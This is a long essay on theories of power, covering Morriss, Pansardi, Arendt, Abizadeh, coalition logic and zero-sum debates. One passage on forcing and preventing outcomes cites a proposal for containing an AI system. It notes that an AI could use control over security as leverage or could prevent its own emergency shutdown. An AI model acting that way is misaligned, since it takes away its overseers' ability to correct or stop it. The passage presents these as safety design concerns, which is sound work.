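In practice, it is hard to find out what B would have done otherwise, especially if the influence has lasted a lifetime. Lukes quotes the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of reasons people might submit to domination. They may not know their true interests, but they may also be getting something in return, lack the means to rebel, or be resisting in secret. If people seem content, we still can't tell which of these reasons applies.

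Karlsson's measure has a deeper problem, because it takes people's desires as given. Suppose the farmer persuades his neighbour that a dry crop is just as good as a watered one. Both harvests are now worth the same to her, so his measured power over her falls from 7 to zero. Yet he has gained control, since he can now close the sluice without her complaining. Li and Dennis's measure has the same problem if the reward it uses changes with the agent's desires.

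De Luca (2024), in *A mathematical theory of power*, lets one person's preferences include another's. If A influences B by an amount *f*, between −1 and 1, and A is not influenced in return, B acts as if her utility were

*f* × (A's utility) + (1 − |*f*|) × (B's own utility)

A positive *f* means B acts partly for A's sake, and a negative *f* means she acts partly against him. De Luca applies this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In his version, each player loses 5 if both betray. If only one does, the betrayer loses nothing and the other loses 6.

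Suppose A is going to betray B, and *f* is zero or positive. If B betrays him too, they both lose 5, so her combined utility is −5. If she cooperates, she loses 6 and he loses nothing, so her combined utility is −6(1 − *f*). Cooperating is better for her if *f* is above 1/6. Compared with mutual betrayal, A then gains 5 and B loses 1 under her earlier preferences, but she is doing what she now wants.

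De Luca's *f* measures how much B acts for A's sake, regardless of why. A mother who gives up her sleep for her baby has a high *f*, and so does a follower whose leader has spent years teaching him devotion. The baby and the leader may therefore have the same power by this measure, even though only the leader set out to get it.

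## Whether an agent with many options and no influence is powerful

The hermit scores high on measures of power-to and zero on measures of power-over. Philosophers and political scientists disagree about whether that makes her powerful. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "powerful" and partly about whether anyone's abilities are independent of other people.

### The case for calling her powerful

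On one view, the hermit has power because power is an ability to bring things about, and many of the hermit's abilities don't require another person. The philosopher Peter Morriss is the best-known defender of this view. His *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987, second edition 2002) argues against theorists such as Dahl and Lukes, who define power by its effects on other people. Fair Start Movement's *What is Power?* (2023), a set of notes on the literature, quotes the main steps of his argument.

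Morriss distinguishes *affecting* something, which means altering it in any way, from *effecting* it, which means accomplishing it. A man who carelessly displays a full wallet affects the thief who robs him, and a bankrupt financier affects the thousands who trusted him with their savings, but neither is exercising power. So affecting people isn't enough for power. Morriss argues that it isn't necessary either, because someone may be able to accomplish things without affecting anything.

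Morriss's example is a machine that brings rain within six hours when someone presses a button. Suppose a gardener owns one, and rain is coming today anyway. Dahl's measure, applied to the weather, gives her a power of 1 − 1 = 0 today and 1 − 0 = 1 on a day that would have stayed dry. But the gardener only wants her plants watered, and she can ensure that on both days. Morriss thinks we usually care about this ability to ensure an outcome, so he says she has the power to make it rain on both days.

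For Morriss, power-over is just one kind of power-to. Parietti (2015) agrees in *On the Concept of Power*. He points out that "can" means "has the power to", so if your power over someone isn't a power to do, get or prevent something, it isn't power at all. He also complains that this makes most definitions of power circular, since they amount to saying that people have power if they have the power to do something. He prefers to define power as a kind of possibility. In a later work quoted by Busch-Jensen (2026), he writes that power refers to "the possibilities open before an actor", which is very close to the idea of an option set.

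In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert says that agents have power to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether an outcome occurs. This includes power over things and over oneself, so the hermit's tools and self-discipline both count toward her power.

### The case against, and Morriss's reply

Lukes objected that theorists who look only at power-to lose sight of conflict. They therefore miss what he saw as the main reason to study power, which is to understand how some people get others to comply. This is a good reason to study power-over, but it doesn't show that the hermit lacks power. Parietti notes that Lukes later accepted power-to as the more basic idea, though he remained more interested in power-over.

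Pansardi raises the stronger objection that power-to itself consists of social relations, so power-to and power-over are two aspects of a single social power. *Conversation analysis and power* quotes her as writing that they "refer to the same social facts". On her account, both involve obtaining an outcome by changing another person's incentives, and this applies even to things that people can do by themselves.

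Few people can do much without the cooperation of others. Morriss (2012), in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, mentions Adrian Mitchell's novel *Man Friday*, in which Friday tells his fellow islanders about England. England is cold, but people there can live indoors only if they pay someone. The islanders' doctor asks whether the English are too foolish to build their own huts, and Friday explains that they don't own any land to build on. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, makes a similar point. In a society, you can lift a boulder partly because other people aren't disposed to stop you, and that may depend on who owns the boulder.

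Morriss agrees that people depend on one another and thinks the point is worth making. But he calls it substantive rather than conceptual, meaning that interdependence is a fact about the world and not part of what "power" means.

An example from his book supports this reply. If Abel can't get out of a locked room, it makes no difference to him whether someone locked him in or the wind blew the door shut. Morriss separates a person's *ability*, roughly what she could do in suitable conditions, from her *ableness*, what she can do as things stand. A hermit who can swim keeps that ability when the river freezes, but she loses the ableness. Other people are among the most important conditions for most of us, while the hermit's conditions are mainly land and weather.

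Morriss also wants a narrower definition of power-over. He contrasts a highway robber, who changes his victim's incentives, with a customer who buys a car at a price the dealer was already willing to accept. The customer has the power to get the car, but it would be odd to say that he has power over the dealer. And if he can afford dealer B's car or dealer C's car, but not both, it is hard to say how much power he has over B. On a wider definition, which includes any ability to change what someone else gets, the customer has some power over the dealer, who ends up with money instead of a car.

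Pansardi answered that a relational definition best fits how social and political theorists use the word "power". She may be right, since people who study governments or social classes rarely need a concept that applies to someone living alone. But even if social theorists use the word that way, the hermit could still have power in another sense. Morriss has the better argument on that question, and many scholars now seem to agree with him. Pansardi herself, writing with Bindi, finds that scholars increasingly treat power-over as a subset of power-to. Their article appears in *The Changing Faces of Power*, the 2021 special issue that *The more things change, the more they…* introduces.

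### Power that people have together

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt went further than Pansardi and denied that individuals have power at all. In a passage that Fair Start Movement quotes, she writes that power "belongs to a group" and lasts only as long as the group keeps together. When we say that someone is in power, she argues, we mean that a group has empowered him to act in its name. She calls what a person has alone "strength".

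By Arendt's definition, neither the hermit nor the ruler has any power of their own. The power to build the ruler's road belongs to his subjects, and he loses the use of it if they stop obeying. This helps explain why a ruler can fall suddenly, while the hermit keeps her skills whatever anyone thinks of her. But Arendt was writing about political power, and her account does not rule out the hermit having another kind of power.

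In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh tries to include both cooperation and conflict. He defines an agent's social power, within a given social setting, as her capacity to

bring about outcomes *O*, with the assistance of agents *X*, despite the resistance of agents *Y*

For the ruler's road, *X* might be the builders and *Y* the farmers whose land it crosses. Abizadeh allows either group to be empty. There is no *Y* if everyone welcomes the road, and no *X* if a burglar works alone. If both groups are empty, only a capacity to bring about outcomes remains, and the hermit has that capacity.

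Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that Abizadeh's definition makes every agent's power social. He proposes defining social power by the people whom the outcome affects, whether or not they resist, instead of by the people who resist. The hermit's power would then be social only if her actions would affect someone. Abizadeh could reply that his own definition requires a social setting, which a hermit on an empty planet doesn't have. But a hermit in a remote corner of a country does have one, and Kolodny's test is clearer for her.

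The political scientist Keith Dowding names the two ideas separately in *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991). *Outcome power* is the ability to bring about outcomes or help bring them about. *Social power* is the ability to do so by deliberately changing other people's incentives. The hermit has outcome power without social power, as do Riker's three participants, who control an outcome but not one another. With these terms, Morriss and Pansardi could agree on everything about the hermit except which of her abilities should be called simply "power".

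### Four test cases

If two hermits each lived alone on an empty planet, one with machines that can move mountains and the other with a stick, it would be strange to deny that the one with the machines is more powerful. Every future either hermit can reach is also *forceable*, meaning that the hermit can secure it whatever others do, because there are no others. Pansardi could say that the hermit with the machines has greater abilities rather than greater power, but then the two sides would disagree only about the word "power".

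Suppose a hermit lives above an inhabited valley, and her dam holds back enough water to flood it. Since unused power still counts, she has power over the people below even if she would never flood them. Abizadeh gives the example of John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. The hermit can give up her power by draining the reservoir, but Mill couldn't give up his without changing the law.

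According to Gilabert, the philosopher Rainer Forst defines power as the ability to influence what other people see as reasons, and regards killing or imprisoning someone as a breakdown of power. By that definition, the hermit would exercise power if she threatened the valley, but not if she flooded it without warning. Gilabert replies that a threat works only if people believe you have the power to carry it out. Gilabert's own definition therefore includes physical force, which seems right, since the people in the valley have at least as much reason to fear a flood as a threat.

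The ruler who can't leave his bed is powerful by almost every definition except Arendt's. Abizadeh describes an even more helpless man, an old mafia boss who is bedridden and can no longer punish anyone. He doesn't need to give orders, because his henchmen are so used to guessing his wishes and carrying them out that they can't imagine living any other way. Abizadeh calls this *elicitory* power, the power to get outcomes without acting.

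A boss whose henchmen would bring him water or kombucha, whichever he wanted, has power even if he does nothing himself. A man who gets clean water from the town supply only benefits from what other people do, because he would still get water if he wanted kombucha. If we measured the boss's power by counting the futures his actions can lead to, he might score close to zero. To measure it properly, we would have to ask how the future varies with what he wants.

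The last case is a rich man whom everyone ignores. If people refuse to deal with him, his money is useless, because he could only use it to get things from other people. If he also owns land and tools, he can live like the hermit, provided that nobody takes them. But if people ignore his opinions and still accept his money, he has both power-to and power-over, because he can hire workers, buy the house next door or evict a tenant.

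Abizadeh's more difficult example is a small business owner who can't move his business, so the government could safely ignore him. But it keeps taxes low because hundreds of other owners would leave if it raised them. If all the owners, including him, came to prefer higher taxes to pay for better schools and skilled workers, the government would raise taxes and he would again get what he wanted. Abizadeh counts this as power because the result follows the owner's preferences as they change. But it follows them only because they change along with everyone else's. This looks more like reliable luck than power, because the tax would stay the same if he alone changed his mind, and nothing he could do would change it.

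### Why it is hard to have many options and no influence

The valley hermit unintentionally gained power over her neighbours by building a dam. This can easily happen to anyone with many options in a shared world. A hermit has no power over others only if she is unable to affect anyone else.

Let *e*(*a*) be everything that happens to other people if the hermit takes the course of action *a*, including what they do, what they can do and what they get. If she has *n* courses of action, she has no power-over only if

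*e*(*a*₁) = *e*(*a*₂) = … = *e*(*a*ₙ)

A single exception to the equation gives her some power over someone. A new option may be such an exception, so gaining options can give her power-over. It can't take any away, as long as her old options still have the same results. Likewise, an extra option can raise Karlsson's measure but can't lower it.

Suppose each of her options has a 99 percent chance of making no difference to anyone else, independently of the others. If she has *n* options, the chance that none of them makes a difference is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 37 percent for 100 options and less than 1 percent for 500. Real options aren't independent, since a mountain range that keeps her smoke away from the village probably keeps her goats away too. But the example shows that a large option set can give someone influence even if nearly all the options in it affect no one else.

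Many ordinary options also involve other people. If the hermit can walk to the village, send a letter or light a signal fire, she can change what somebody does. For her to have no influence over others, we have to remove these options, which leaves her with fewer than a similar person who can leave. New skills cause the same problem. If she learns to set broken bones, she can decide whether an injured neighbour walks again, even if she never treats anyone.

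This argument doesn't apply to separate worlds where there is nobody to affect, such as a planet that stays empty. But if settlers will arrive in fifty years, the hermit can cut down the forests or leave them standing, and so has power over people who may not have been born yet.

The argument also doesn't show that her influence is large. Lukes observed that we all constantly affect one another in countless ways, so a useful concept of power has to pick out the effects that matter. If the hermit can paint her door any of a thousand colours, and people sometimes walk past, she has a thousand options but trivial power-over. A second dam might give her only one more option but far more power-over.

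She may also affect people without having power over them. If waste from her hut seeps into a distant well without her knowing, she affects the people who drink from it, but she isn't accomplishing anything. Once she learns where the waste goes, she can choose whether to poison the well, so her knowledge has turned an accidental effect into power.

Finally, the argument depends on a broad definition of power-over. Under Morriss's narrower definition, or Dowding's notion of social power, the hermit could affect other people's lives in many ways without having power over them. Even under the broad definition, her new power may be good for her neighbours, since they are better off living near someone who can set bones, provided she is willing to help.

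### Which idea suits which purpose

Morriss writes that we talk about power to know what people can do, to decide whom to blame, and to judge a society. He thinks power-to is more useful than power-over for all three. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* explains that, for the feminist theorist Amy Allen, power-over helps us understand how some groups dominate others, while power-to helps us understand how the people they dominate still manage to resist.

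To predict outcomes, we need to know an agent's power-to, the agent's luck (in Barry's sense), and what the agent wants. Through luck, a gardener in a wet country may get as much rain as one who owns a rain machine in a desert. And we can infer from the dam that the hermit could flood the valley, but not that she will, because that also depends on what she wants.

Power-to is also the better guide to responsibility. As Morriss points out, we excuse people who couldn't have brought about or prevented an outcome, and blame people who could have acted and chose not to. If the hermit sees a landslide coming and stays silent when she could warn the village, she is partly to blame, even though she has never tried to influence anyone.

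Measuring the difference one person makes can mislead us here. In another of Abizadeh's examples, three assassins push a car over a cliff with a victim in the boot, and any two of them could have done it. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died without his help, so each made no difference, but all three are responsible. Abizadeh says that each had some power *with* the others.

To judge how dangerous someone is, we mainly need to know about their power-over, including power they haven't used. A hermit on a permanently empty planet endangers nobody, whatever her machines can do. People who live below a dam have to consider the worst its owner could do to them as well as what she intends, because her intentions could change or the dam could pass to someone else. The owner may be completely trustworthy, but if she dies and her nephew inherits the dam, he will have the same power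 over the valley.

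## What counts as reachable when others are acting too

A hermit on an empty planet can force every future she can reach. Once other people are acting too, "reachable" can mean three different things:

- reachable if the others cooperate
- reachable given what we expect the others to do
- forceable whatever the others do

Suppose Ann and Ben arrive at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge, and both want to cross at noon. Each can drive or wait, and has to choose without seeing what the other does.

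| | Ben drives | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann drives** | They meet in the middle and get stuck | Ann crosses |
| **Ann waits** | Ben crosses | Both stay where they are |

Ann's option set contains two courses of action. If she waits, she stays at her end whatever Ben does. If she drives, she crosses if he waits and gets stuck if he drives. Ben's option set is the same with the names swapped. The futures they can reach depend on which meaning we use:

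| Meaning of "reachable" | Ann can | Ben can |
|---|---|---|
| If the other cooperates | cross, get stuck or stay | cross, get stuck or stay |
| If we expect both to wait | cross or stay | cross or stay |
| If we expect both to drive | get stuck or stay | get stuck or stay |
| If we expect Ann to drive and Ben to wait | cross or stay | get stuck or stay |
| Whatever the other does | stay | stay |

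If we assume cooperation, each traveller can cross at noon, although they can't both do so. If we go by expectations, the answer depends on their habits. When both are known to be polite, each counts as able to cross, because each would get across by driving while the other waited. But if both behave as expected, both wait and nobody crosses. If we only count what a traveller can do regardless of how the other acts, neither can cross.

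Adding up what each agent could get if the others cooperated overstates what they can get together. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives an example with two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 if it is alone on the motorway and 3 if both take it, or 2 if it is alone on the beach road and 0 if both take that. Either car could score 6, but their best average is 4, when they take different roads. A car can guarantee itself only 3, by taking the motorway. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, so we would expect both to take it and score 3.

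Empowerment and POWER treat other people as part of the environment, so they measure what an agent can reach given how we expect others to act. Two agents can both score high because of the same bridge, and Ann's score can fall just because Ben has become more aggressive.

### Listing what someone can force

Ann can't force any one of the four outcomes on the bridge, but she isn't powerless. By driving, she can make sure that Ben doesn't cross. Game theorists record this kind of power with an *effectivity function*, which lists the sets of outcomes that each person or group can force. Moulin and Peleg (1982), in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, used effectivity functions to describe which coalitions on a committee can block which outcomes. A set of outcomes *X* is on a group's list if

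the group has a choice of actions such that, whatever everyone else does, the outcome is in *X*

Ann can force the outcome into {Ann crosses, both get stuck} by driving and into {Ben crosses, both stay} by waiting, so both sets are on her list. Every larger set that includes either one is also on the list, because any outcome in the smaller set is also in the larger one.

Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, turned this idea into *coalition logic*. Its basic formula, [*C*]φ, means that group *C* can make φ true whatever the others do. Pauly objected that simpler logics of action consider each agent in isolation, so they can't express what happens when agents act at once. In such a logic, we could express that Ann can cross and that Ben can cross, but not that they get stuck if both try.

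*Alternating-time temporal logic* extends coalition logic from one round of choices to a sequence of them, as *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) explains. If Ann and Ben could try again every hour, Ann could always wait, which would ensure that she never gets stuck. She couldn't ensure that she eventually crosses, because Ben could drive whenever she did.

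Being unable to force something is different from having no control over it. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, therefore asks both whether a group can force an outcome and whether it can prevent it:

| Can force it | Can prevent it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A dictator deciding on a law |
| Yes | No | One of several monitors, each of whom can trigger an emergency shutdown |
| No | Yes | A member of a board that needs everyone's consent to pass a motion |
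| No | No | A voter who can neither pass nor veto a bill alone |

Ann and Ben are both like the board member when it comes to Ann's crossing. Ann can prevent it by waiting and Ben can prevent it by driving, but neither can force it.

Wang suggests that developers who want to contain an AI system may need to put it in the last row for critical matters, where it can neither force nor prevent the outcome. An AI that can guarantee no security breach might use that ability as leverage. Many safety purposes don't require a restriction this strict. For an emergency shutdown, the main danger is an AI that can prevent it. An AI that can trigger its own shutdown is less worrying, unless people depend on it so much that it could threaten to stop working.

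### Why two agents can't force incompatible outcomes

Suppose Ann has an action that guarantees an outcome in set *X*, and Ben has one that guarantees an outcome in set *Y*. If they both take these actions, the outcome is in both sets. So *X* and *Y* must have at least one outcome in common, which means two agents can't each have the power to force outcomes that exclude one another. The same proof works for two groups with no members in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) calls this condition "regularity".

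Forceable power over a contested outcome is therefore rival, meaning that if one agent has it, the other can't have it. Suppose the local council installs a barrier that stops traffic from Ben's side at noon. Ann can now force her crossing, so Ben can't force his. He couldn't before either, but he has lost the power to block Ann. In general, when someone gains the power to force an outcome, anyone who could have prevented it no longer can.

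Sometimes no one has such power to lose. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Ann wins if the coins match and Ben wins if they don't. Neither can force a win. Wang uses this game to show that one side can lack control without the other having it. But if one side can decide a matter either way, the other can't decide it at all.

A list of the outcomes a player can force can miss a loss of power when chance is involved. In matching pennies, each player can guarantee a 50 percent chance of winning by tossing the coin. If Ben had to show his coin first, Ann could always match it and win. Her guaranteed chance of winning would rise to 100 percent, and his would fall to zero. But he can't force a win in either version, so his list would show no loss.

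The consistency condition also applies to these guaranteed chances. If Ann can guarantee one outcome with a probability of at least *p*, and Ben can guarantee an incompatible outcome with a probability of at least *q*, then

*p* + *q* ≤ 1

Otherwise they could both act on their guarantees, and two outcomes that exclude one another would have probabilities adding up to more than 1.

One person's forceable power over one matter doesn't reduce another's forceable power over a separate matter. If Ann and Ben farm in different valleys, each can force a choice of crop, and Ann can obtain seed for a third crop without taking any choice from Ben. They can also combine their powers to force wheat in her valley and beans in his. People can sometimes turn a contested matter into two separate ones. If the council added a second lane to the bridge, Ann and Ben could each force their own crossing.

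### When one person's action rules out another's

The proof assumes that Ann and Ben can take their chosen actions at the same time. Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, argue that this isn't always possible. If a room has one chair, either of two people can sit on it, but they can't both do so. In another example, an earthquake traps Adam and Bob in a laboratory where poisonous gas may leak, and there is only one gas mask. Either man can ensure his own survival by wearing it, but they can't ensure that both survive.

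These actions are *conditionally available*, meaning that whether one person can take them depends on what the others do at the same time. If we count them, the consistency condition no longer holds. Adam can then ensure that he is the one wearing the mask, and Bob can ensure that Bob is. What each can ensure is close to what he could reach if the other cooperated.

We could avoid the problem by describing the actions as attempts, since both men can *try* to put on the mask. Li and Ju object that people can try anything, so every combination of actions would be available, yet it plainly makes sense to say that two people can't sit on the chair at the same time. They add that the result of two competing attempts is often unpredictable.

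But attempts work well enough for measuring power. We can still express that two people can't share the chair, because no pair of attempts ends with both sitting on it. When the result of an attempt is unpredictable, we can say the attempt forces an outcome only if every possible result includes that outcome. Li and Ju describe two people trying to go through a narrow doorway. If both try, either both fail or the stronger one gets through. So the stronger person can't ensure that she gets through, but by trying she can ensure that the weaker one doesn't.

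### Who chooses first

Someone who sees what others have chosen can force more outcomes than someone who has to guess. If Ben chooses after seeing whether Ann has driven onto the bridge, he can ensure that exactly one of them crosses, by waiting if she drives and driving if she waits. He couldn't ensure this when they chose at the same time.

Newman and colleagues show that a group never loses forceable power when its members choose later. They also show that when people move in a fixed order and see all earlier moves, then for any group and any yes-or-no question, either the group can force a yes or everyone else together can force a no, but not both. Standoffs like matching pennies, where neither side can force a win, arise only when people choose without seeing each other's moves.

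Yet a driver often does better by going first. If Ben sees Ann drive onto the bridge, we would expect him to wait, because driving would only get him stuck. By going first, Ann makes her crossing reachable given what we expect of Ben, but not forceable, because he could still block her.

For a similar reason, Sourbut and colleagues measure an agent's capability by how close it comes to the best result it could get given what the others are doing, rather than by counting its strategies. They note that an agent can sometimes make an opponent back down by giving up some of its own options.

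### Whether a future includes other people

Any measure of reachable futures also depends on whether a "future" describes only the agent's own situation or the state of the whole world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that game theorists face this choice whenever they list the outcomes of a game. They can describe a vote by its result alone or by how each country voted, depending on what they want to study.

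Suppose the hermit whose dam can flood the valley below plants either wheat or beans each year, and either holds back the water or releases it. Her choice about the water doesn't affect her own land. If a future includes only her own situation, she has two reachable futures and 1 bit of empowerment. If it includes the whole world, she has four and 2 bits. The extra bit comes entirely from her power over the people in the valley.

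When futures describe the whole world, power-over is part of power-to. Forst, as Gilabert explains, takes having power over people to mean being able to deliberately change how they think and act. Their thoughts and actions are part of the world, so this is a power to bring about certain futures. If futures describe only the agent's own situation, power over other people adds to power-to only if what they do affects the agent, as when a ruler's servants bring him dinner.

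But a future that describes the whole world is harder to force. Ann can ensure that she stays at her end of the bridge by waiting, but she can't also determine whether Ben crosses. Likewise, suppose Ann and Ben have neighbouring farms and each plants wheat or beans. Each can force either crop on their own farm. The two farms together have four possible futures, and neither farmer can force any of them.

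This choice also affects how much of people's power is rival. If Ann and Ben care only about their own farms, both can force what they want. If Ann wants wheat on both farms and Ben wants beans on both, neither can, and no new tool or skill could let both do so. Measuring agents by goals about the whole world can therefore make them look like rivals when they aren't. This affected the results of at least one simulation of a human and an AI. But if agents do care about the whole world, measuring only their own situations would hide a real conflict.

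### What groups can force

Neither Ann nor Ben can force a crossing alone, but together they can force any of the four outcomes on the bridge. This suggests a precise definition of *power with*. A group has it over an outcome if the group can force the outcome and no smaller group within it can. In Abizadeh's example of the three assassins and the car, any two can push the car over the cliff and none can do it alone, so each pair has power with one another.

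Some cases that fit the definition are trivial. Two farmers in different valleys can together force "wheat here and beans there", but they are just using their separate powers at the same time. On the bridge, by contrast, Ann can't be sure of reaching the other side without Ben's help. The definition also fits part of Arendt's idea that power belongs to groups, while allowing that individuals have power too.

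The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates group power with the voting rules of the European Economic Community, which had six members from 1958 to 1973. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. An act proposed by the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. No country could pass or block such an act alone, but the three largest could pass one together.

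Luxembourg's vote never made a difference to these acts. Every other country had an even number of votes, so the others could never have exactly 11 votes and need one more. But if the Commission had not proposed the act, the 12 votes had to come from at least four countries. The three largest could then no longer pass acts by themselves and needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. The three smallest gained the power to block acts by voting together.

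An effectivity function lists what a group could force if its members agreed, whether or not they are likely to. In the encyclopedia's example, the six countries are deciding how much to spend on border protection. Germany wants to spend 1 or 2 million euros, France and the Netherlands want exactly 5 million, Belgium wants 4 or 5 million, and Italy wants between 5 and 10 million. If the plan is to spend 1 million, France, Belgium and the Netherlands would rather spend 5 million, but they have only eight votes. Italy also prefers 5 million and brings them to 12 votes, so the four countries are able and willing to change the plan. France, Germany and Italy also have 12 votes, but there is no budget all three want, because no amount suits both Germany and France.

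## Whether the total of power or freedom is fixed

Two people can't both have the power to force incompatible outcomes, but both can gain power over separate matters. Some political theorists claim more broadly that the total amount of power is fixed, so one party's gain is always someone else's loss. The philosopher Hillel Steiner makes a similar claim about freedom.

### Theorists who treat power as fixed

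The idea is very old. In his 2012 review of the debate, Read cites Benedict Anderson's account of ancient Javanese thought, in which the universe holds a constant amount of power, so a ruler can gain power only by taking it from somewhere else. The mercantilists, who made economic policy in early modern Europe, thought the same about power and wealth, and concluded that a country grows rich by making its trading partners poorer.

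The international relations scholar Robert Gilpin agreed with the mercantilists about power but not about wealth. He wrote in 1975 that two states may both grow richer, but that "one state's gain of power is by necessity another's loss". John Mearsheimer, another realist, wrote in 2001 that every state's overriding goal is to maximise its share of world power at the expense of other states. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), Riker recommended treating democratic politics as purely zero-sum. He admitted that the participants share some advantages, but thought that ignoring these shared advantages would let researchers concentrate on one precise problem, "how to win".

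Only Gilpin's claim implies that the total is fixed. Mearsheimer describes what states want, and they could want larger shares of a growing total. Riker was simplifying, and he knew that he was leaving something out.

Researchers can also assume a fixed total without meaning to. Dahl's definition of power allows A to help B. But to study power in practice, Dahl and others had to decide what B would have done without A's influence. According to Read, they assumed that B would have followed his own preferences, so they looked for open conflicts and recorded who prevailed. Researchers who study only such conflicts will find a loser for every winner, which can make the total of power look fixed.

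### Shares and ranks

Shares always add up to one. If a group's members have means *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₙ, with a total of *M*, each member's share is its own means divided by *M*, and the shares add up to

(*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ)/*M* = *M*/*M* = 1

This is true however large *M* becomes. Here are two states with invented numbers for their means:

| | A's means | B's means | A's share | B's share |
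|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 40 | 60% | 40% |
| Both double | 120 | 80 | 60% | 40% |
| A grows faster than B | 90 | 45 | 67% | 33% |
| Both lose half | 30 | 20 | 60% | 40% |

If A's means grow faster than B's, B loses share even though it has more means than before. Their shares stay the same if both lose half of what they had. Ranks work in the same way, since nobody can move up a list unless someone else moves down. The same is true of the Shapley–Shubik index, whose scores always add up to 1, and of Hobbes's "excess" of one person's power over another's.

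Gilpin is therefore right if "power" means relative position, but only because of how he measures power. We need to find out when relative position determines what people can do. Suppose A and B go to war, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined means. A's faster growth then cuts B's chance from 40 to 33 percent. But if B wants to drain its marshes, having 45 is better than having 40, and A's 90 makes no difference.

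Even when the total is fixed, two parties can both gain at the expense of a third. If three states hold 40, 30 and 30 percent of the total, and the first two conquer the third and divide its share equally, they end up with 55 and 45 percent. According to Read, Machiavelli saw ancient Rome this way. The Senate and the people could both gain power by conquering someone else, but turned on each other when they had no external enemy.

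Realists care about relative position because they think a state's power depends on its ability to win wars. *Power Analysis and World Politics* (Baldwin, 1979) argues that power depends much more on who is trying to get whom to do what. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a country that can deter a nuclear attack can't easily exchange that ability for leadership of the Third World. A candidate for mayor who threatened voters with nuclear attack would certainly lose, and planes loaded with nuclear weapons did not help rescue the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea had seized.

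If Baldwin is right that power has no common unit like money, it is hard to say what the fixed total would consist of. Read also quotes Baldwin's point that A's power over B can increase at the same time as B's power over A. For example, suppose two farmers live on opposite sides of a mountain and can't contact each other, so neither has any power over the other. They then put up a telephone line. If each would come to help 80 percent of the time when asked, and never otherwise, Dahl's formula now gives each a power of 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 over the other.

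### Parsons's answer to Mills

The best-known attack on the idea of a fixed total is the sociologist Talcott Parsons's 1957 reply to *The Power Elite* (1956). In that book, the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that real power in America was becoming concentrated in a small, privileged and irresponsible class. Parsons argued that Mills had misunderstood power by seeing it only as a way for one group to get what it wants by stopping another group from getting what it wants. Parsons thought power was more like wealth. People compete over how to divide it, but a society first has to produce it, and can use it for goals that its members share.

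Parsons developed the comparison in 1963 with an analogy to banking. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, and the bank lends the money to firms whose investments make the whole economy larger. In the same way, citizens trust a government with new powers and accept new obligations, so the government can do things it couldn't before. His main example was the New Deal, the expansion of the American government's role in the economy in the 1930s.

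The process can also reverse. If too many depositors demand their money at once, the credit system collapses. Parsons thought that McCarthyism, the campaign of accusations against supposed communists in the 1950s, did something similar to political power by destroying trust in government. His theory also allows for a constant-sum case between growth and collapse, since a political system may settle into a routine in which it creates no new power and one party can gain only if another loses.

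Read considers Parsons's theory the most fully developed of its kind, despite its age. The most serious of his several objections is that Parsons describes the power of a whole society without explaining what happens to the people in it. Read compares him to an economist who can track a country's total output but can't say anything useful about a typical household's income.

Parsons's theory that total power can grow doesn't refute Mills's claim that the elite gains power at everyone else's expense, because both can be true at once. Suppose that total power grows from 100 to 150, while the elite's power grows from 50 to 110. Everyone else's power then falls from 50 to 40.

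Something like this may have happened when the first states formed, around 3000 BC. The sociologist Michael Mann used Parsons's theory to explain how these states became much more powerful than earlier societies. But he speculated that most of their inhabitants lost by the change because they could no longer leave. Parsons also gives no way to distinguish goals that people really share from a ruling group's goals presented as everybody's.

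Read thinks Arendt handles individuals better, because in her account people who act together in public also show what is distinctive about each of them. But she treats power as more or less either present, when people act together, or absent, when they disperse, so we can't use her theory to tell whether the total has gone up or down. She also insists that power and violence are opposites, yet she attributes the Vietnamese guerrillas' success against the American military to their power, although they used violence very effectively. Read thinks it is a mistake to set aside the violent part of politics, as Arendt does, or the cooperative part, as Riker does.

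Morriss says that power is "never constant-sum", though he accepts that in some circumstances one person can gain power only when another loses it. The first claim follows from his view that power is an ability to accomplish things. If a hermit learns to weave, she gains an ability without anyone losing one. Read replies that the question becomes difficult only when we ask how one person's power-over affects another person's power-to. This criticism is fair because Morriss shows that one person can gain power without others losing any, but says little about when this will happen.

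### How conflict and cooperation can grow together

Read argues that conflict and cooperation can increase together under good conditions, though theorists on both sides tend to assume that more conflict means less cooperation. His main example is democratic elections. Rival parties can compete openly for office only because they cooperate in maintaining the rules. The losing party won't accept defeat unless the rules protect its ability to act and to compete again. People had to create these rules and sometimes have to defend them, but theorists who study only how parties win take them for granted, like the sidelines and referees in a football match.

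Read draws on the political theorist Mark Haugaard, who argues that democratic rules increase the total power in a political system. The loser of a power struggle in a democracy may win next time, while in other systems the loser may remain powerless for good.

Suppose two equally strong parties can either fight once, with the winner ruling forever, or hold an election every four years. Either way, each can expect to hold office half the time. Office is still constant-sum, because only one party can hold it at a time. But both parties gain from elections in other ways, because the loser can still organise, publish and campaign, and neither has to fight a civil war. Read points out that Haugaard's argument also requires losers to have a real chance of winning later. A party that is certain to lose every election gains much less from the rules.

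In international relations, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued in 1977 that when states depend on one another, they have more reason to cooperate but may also have more to argue about. They didn't say whether this meant the total amount of power could change.

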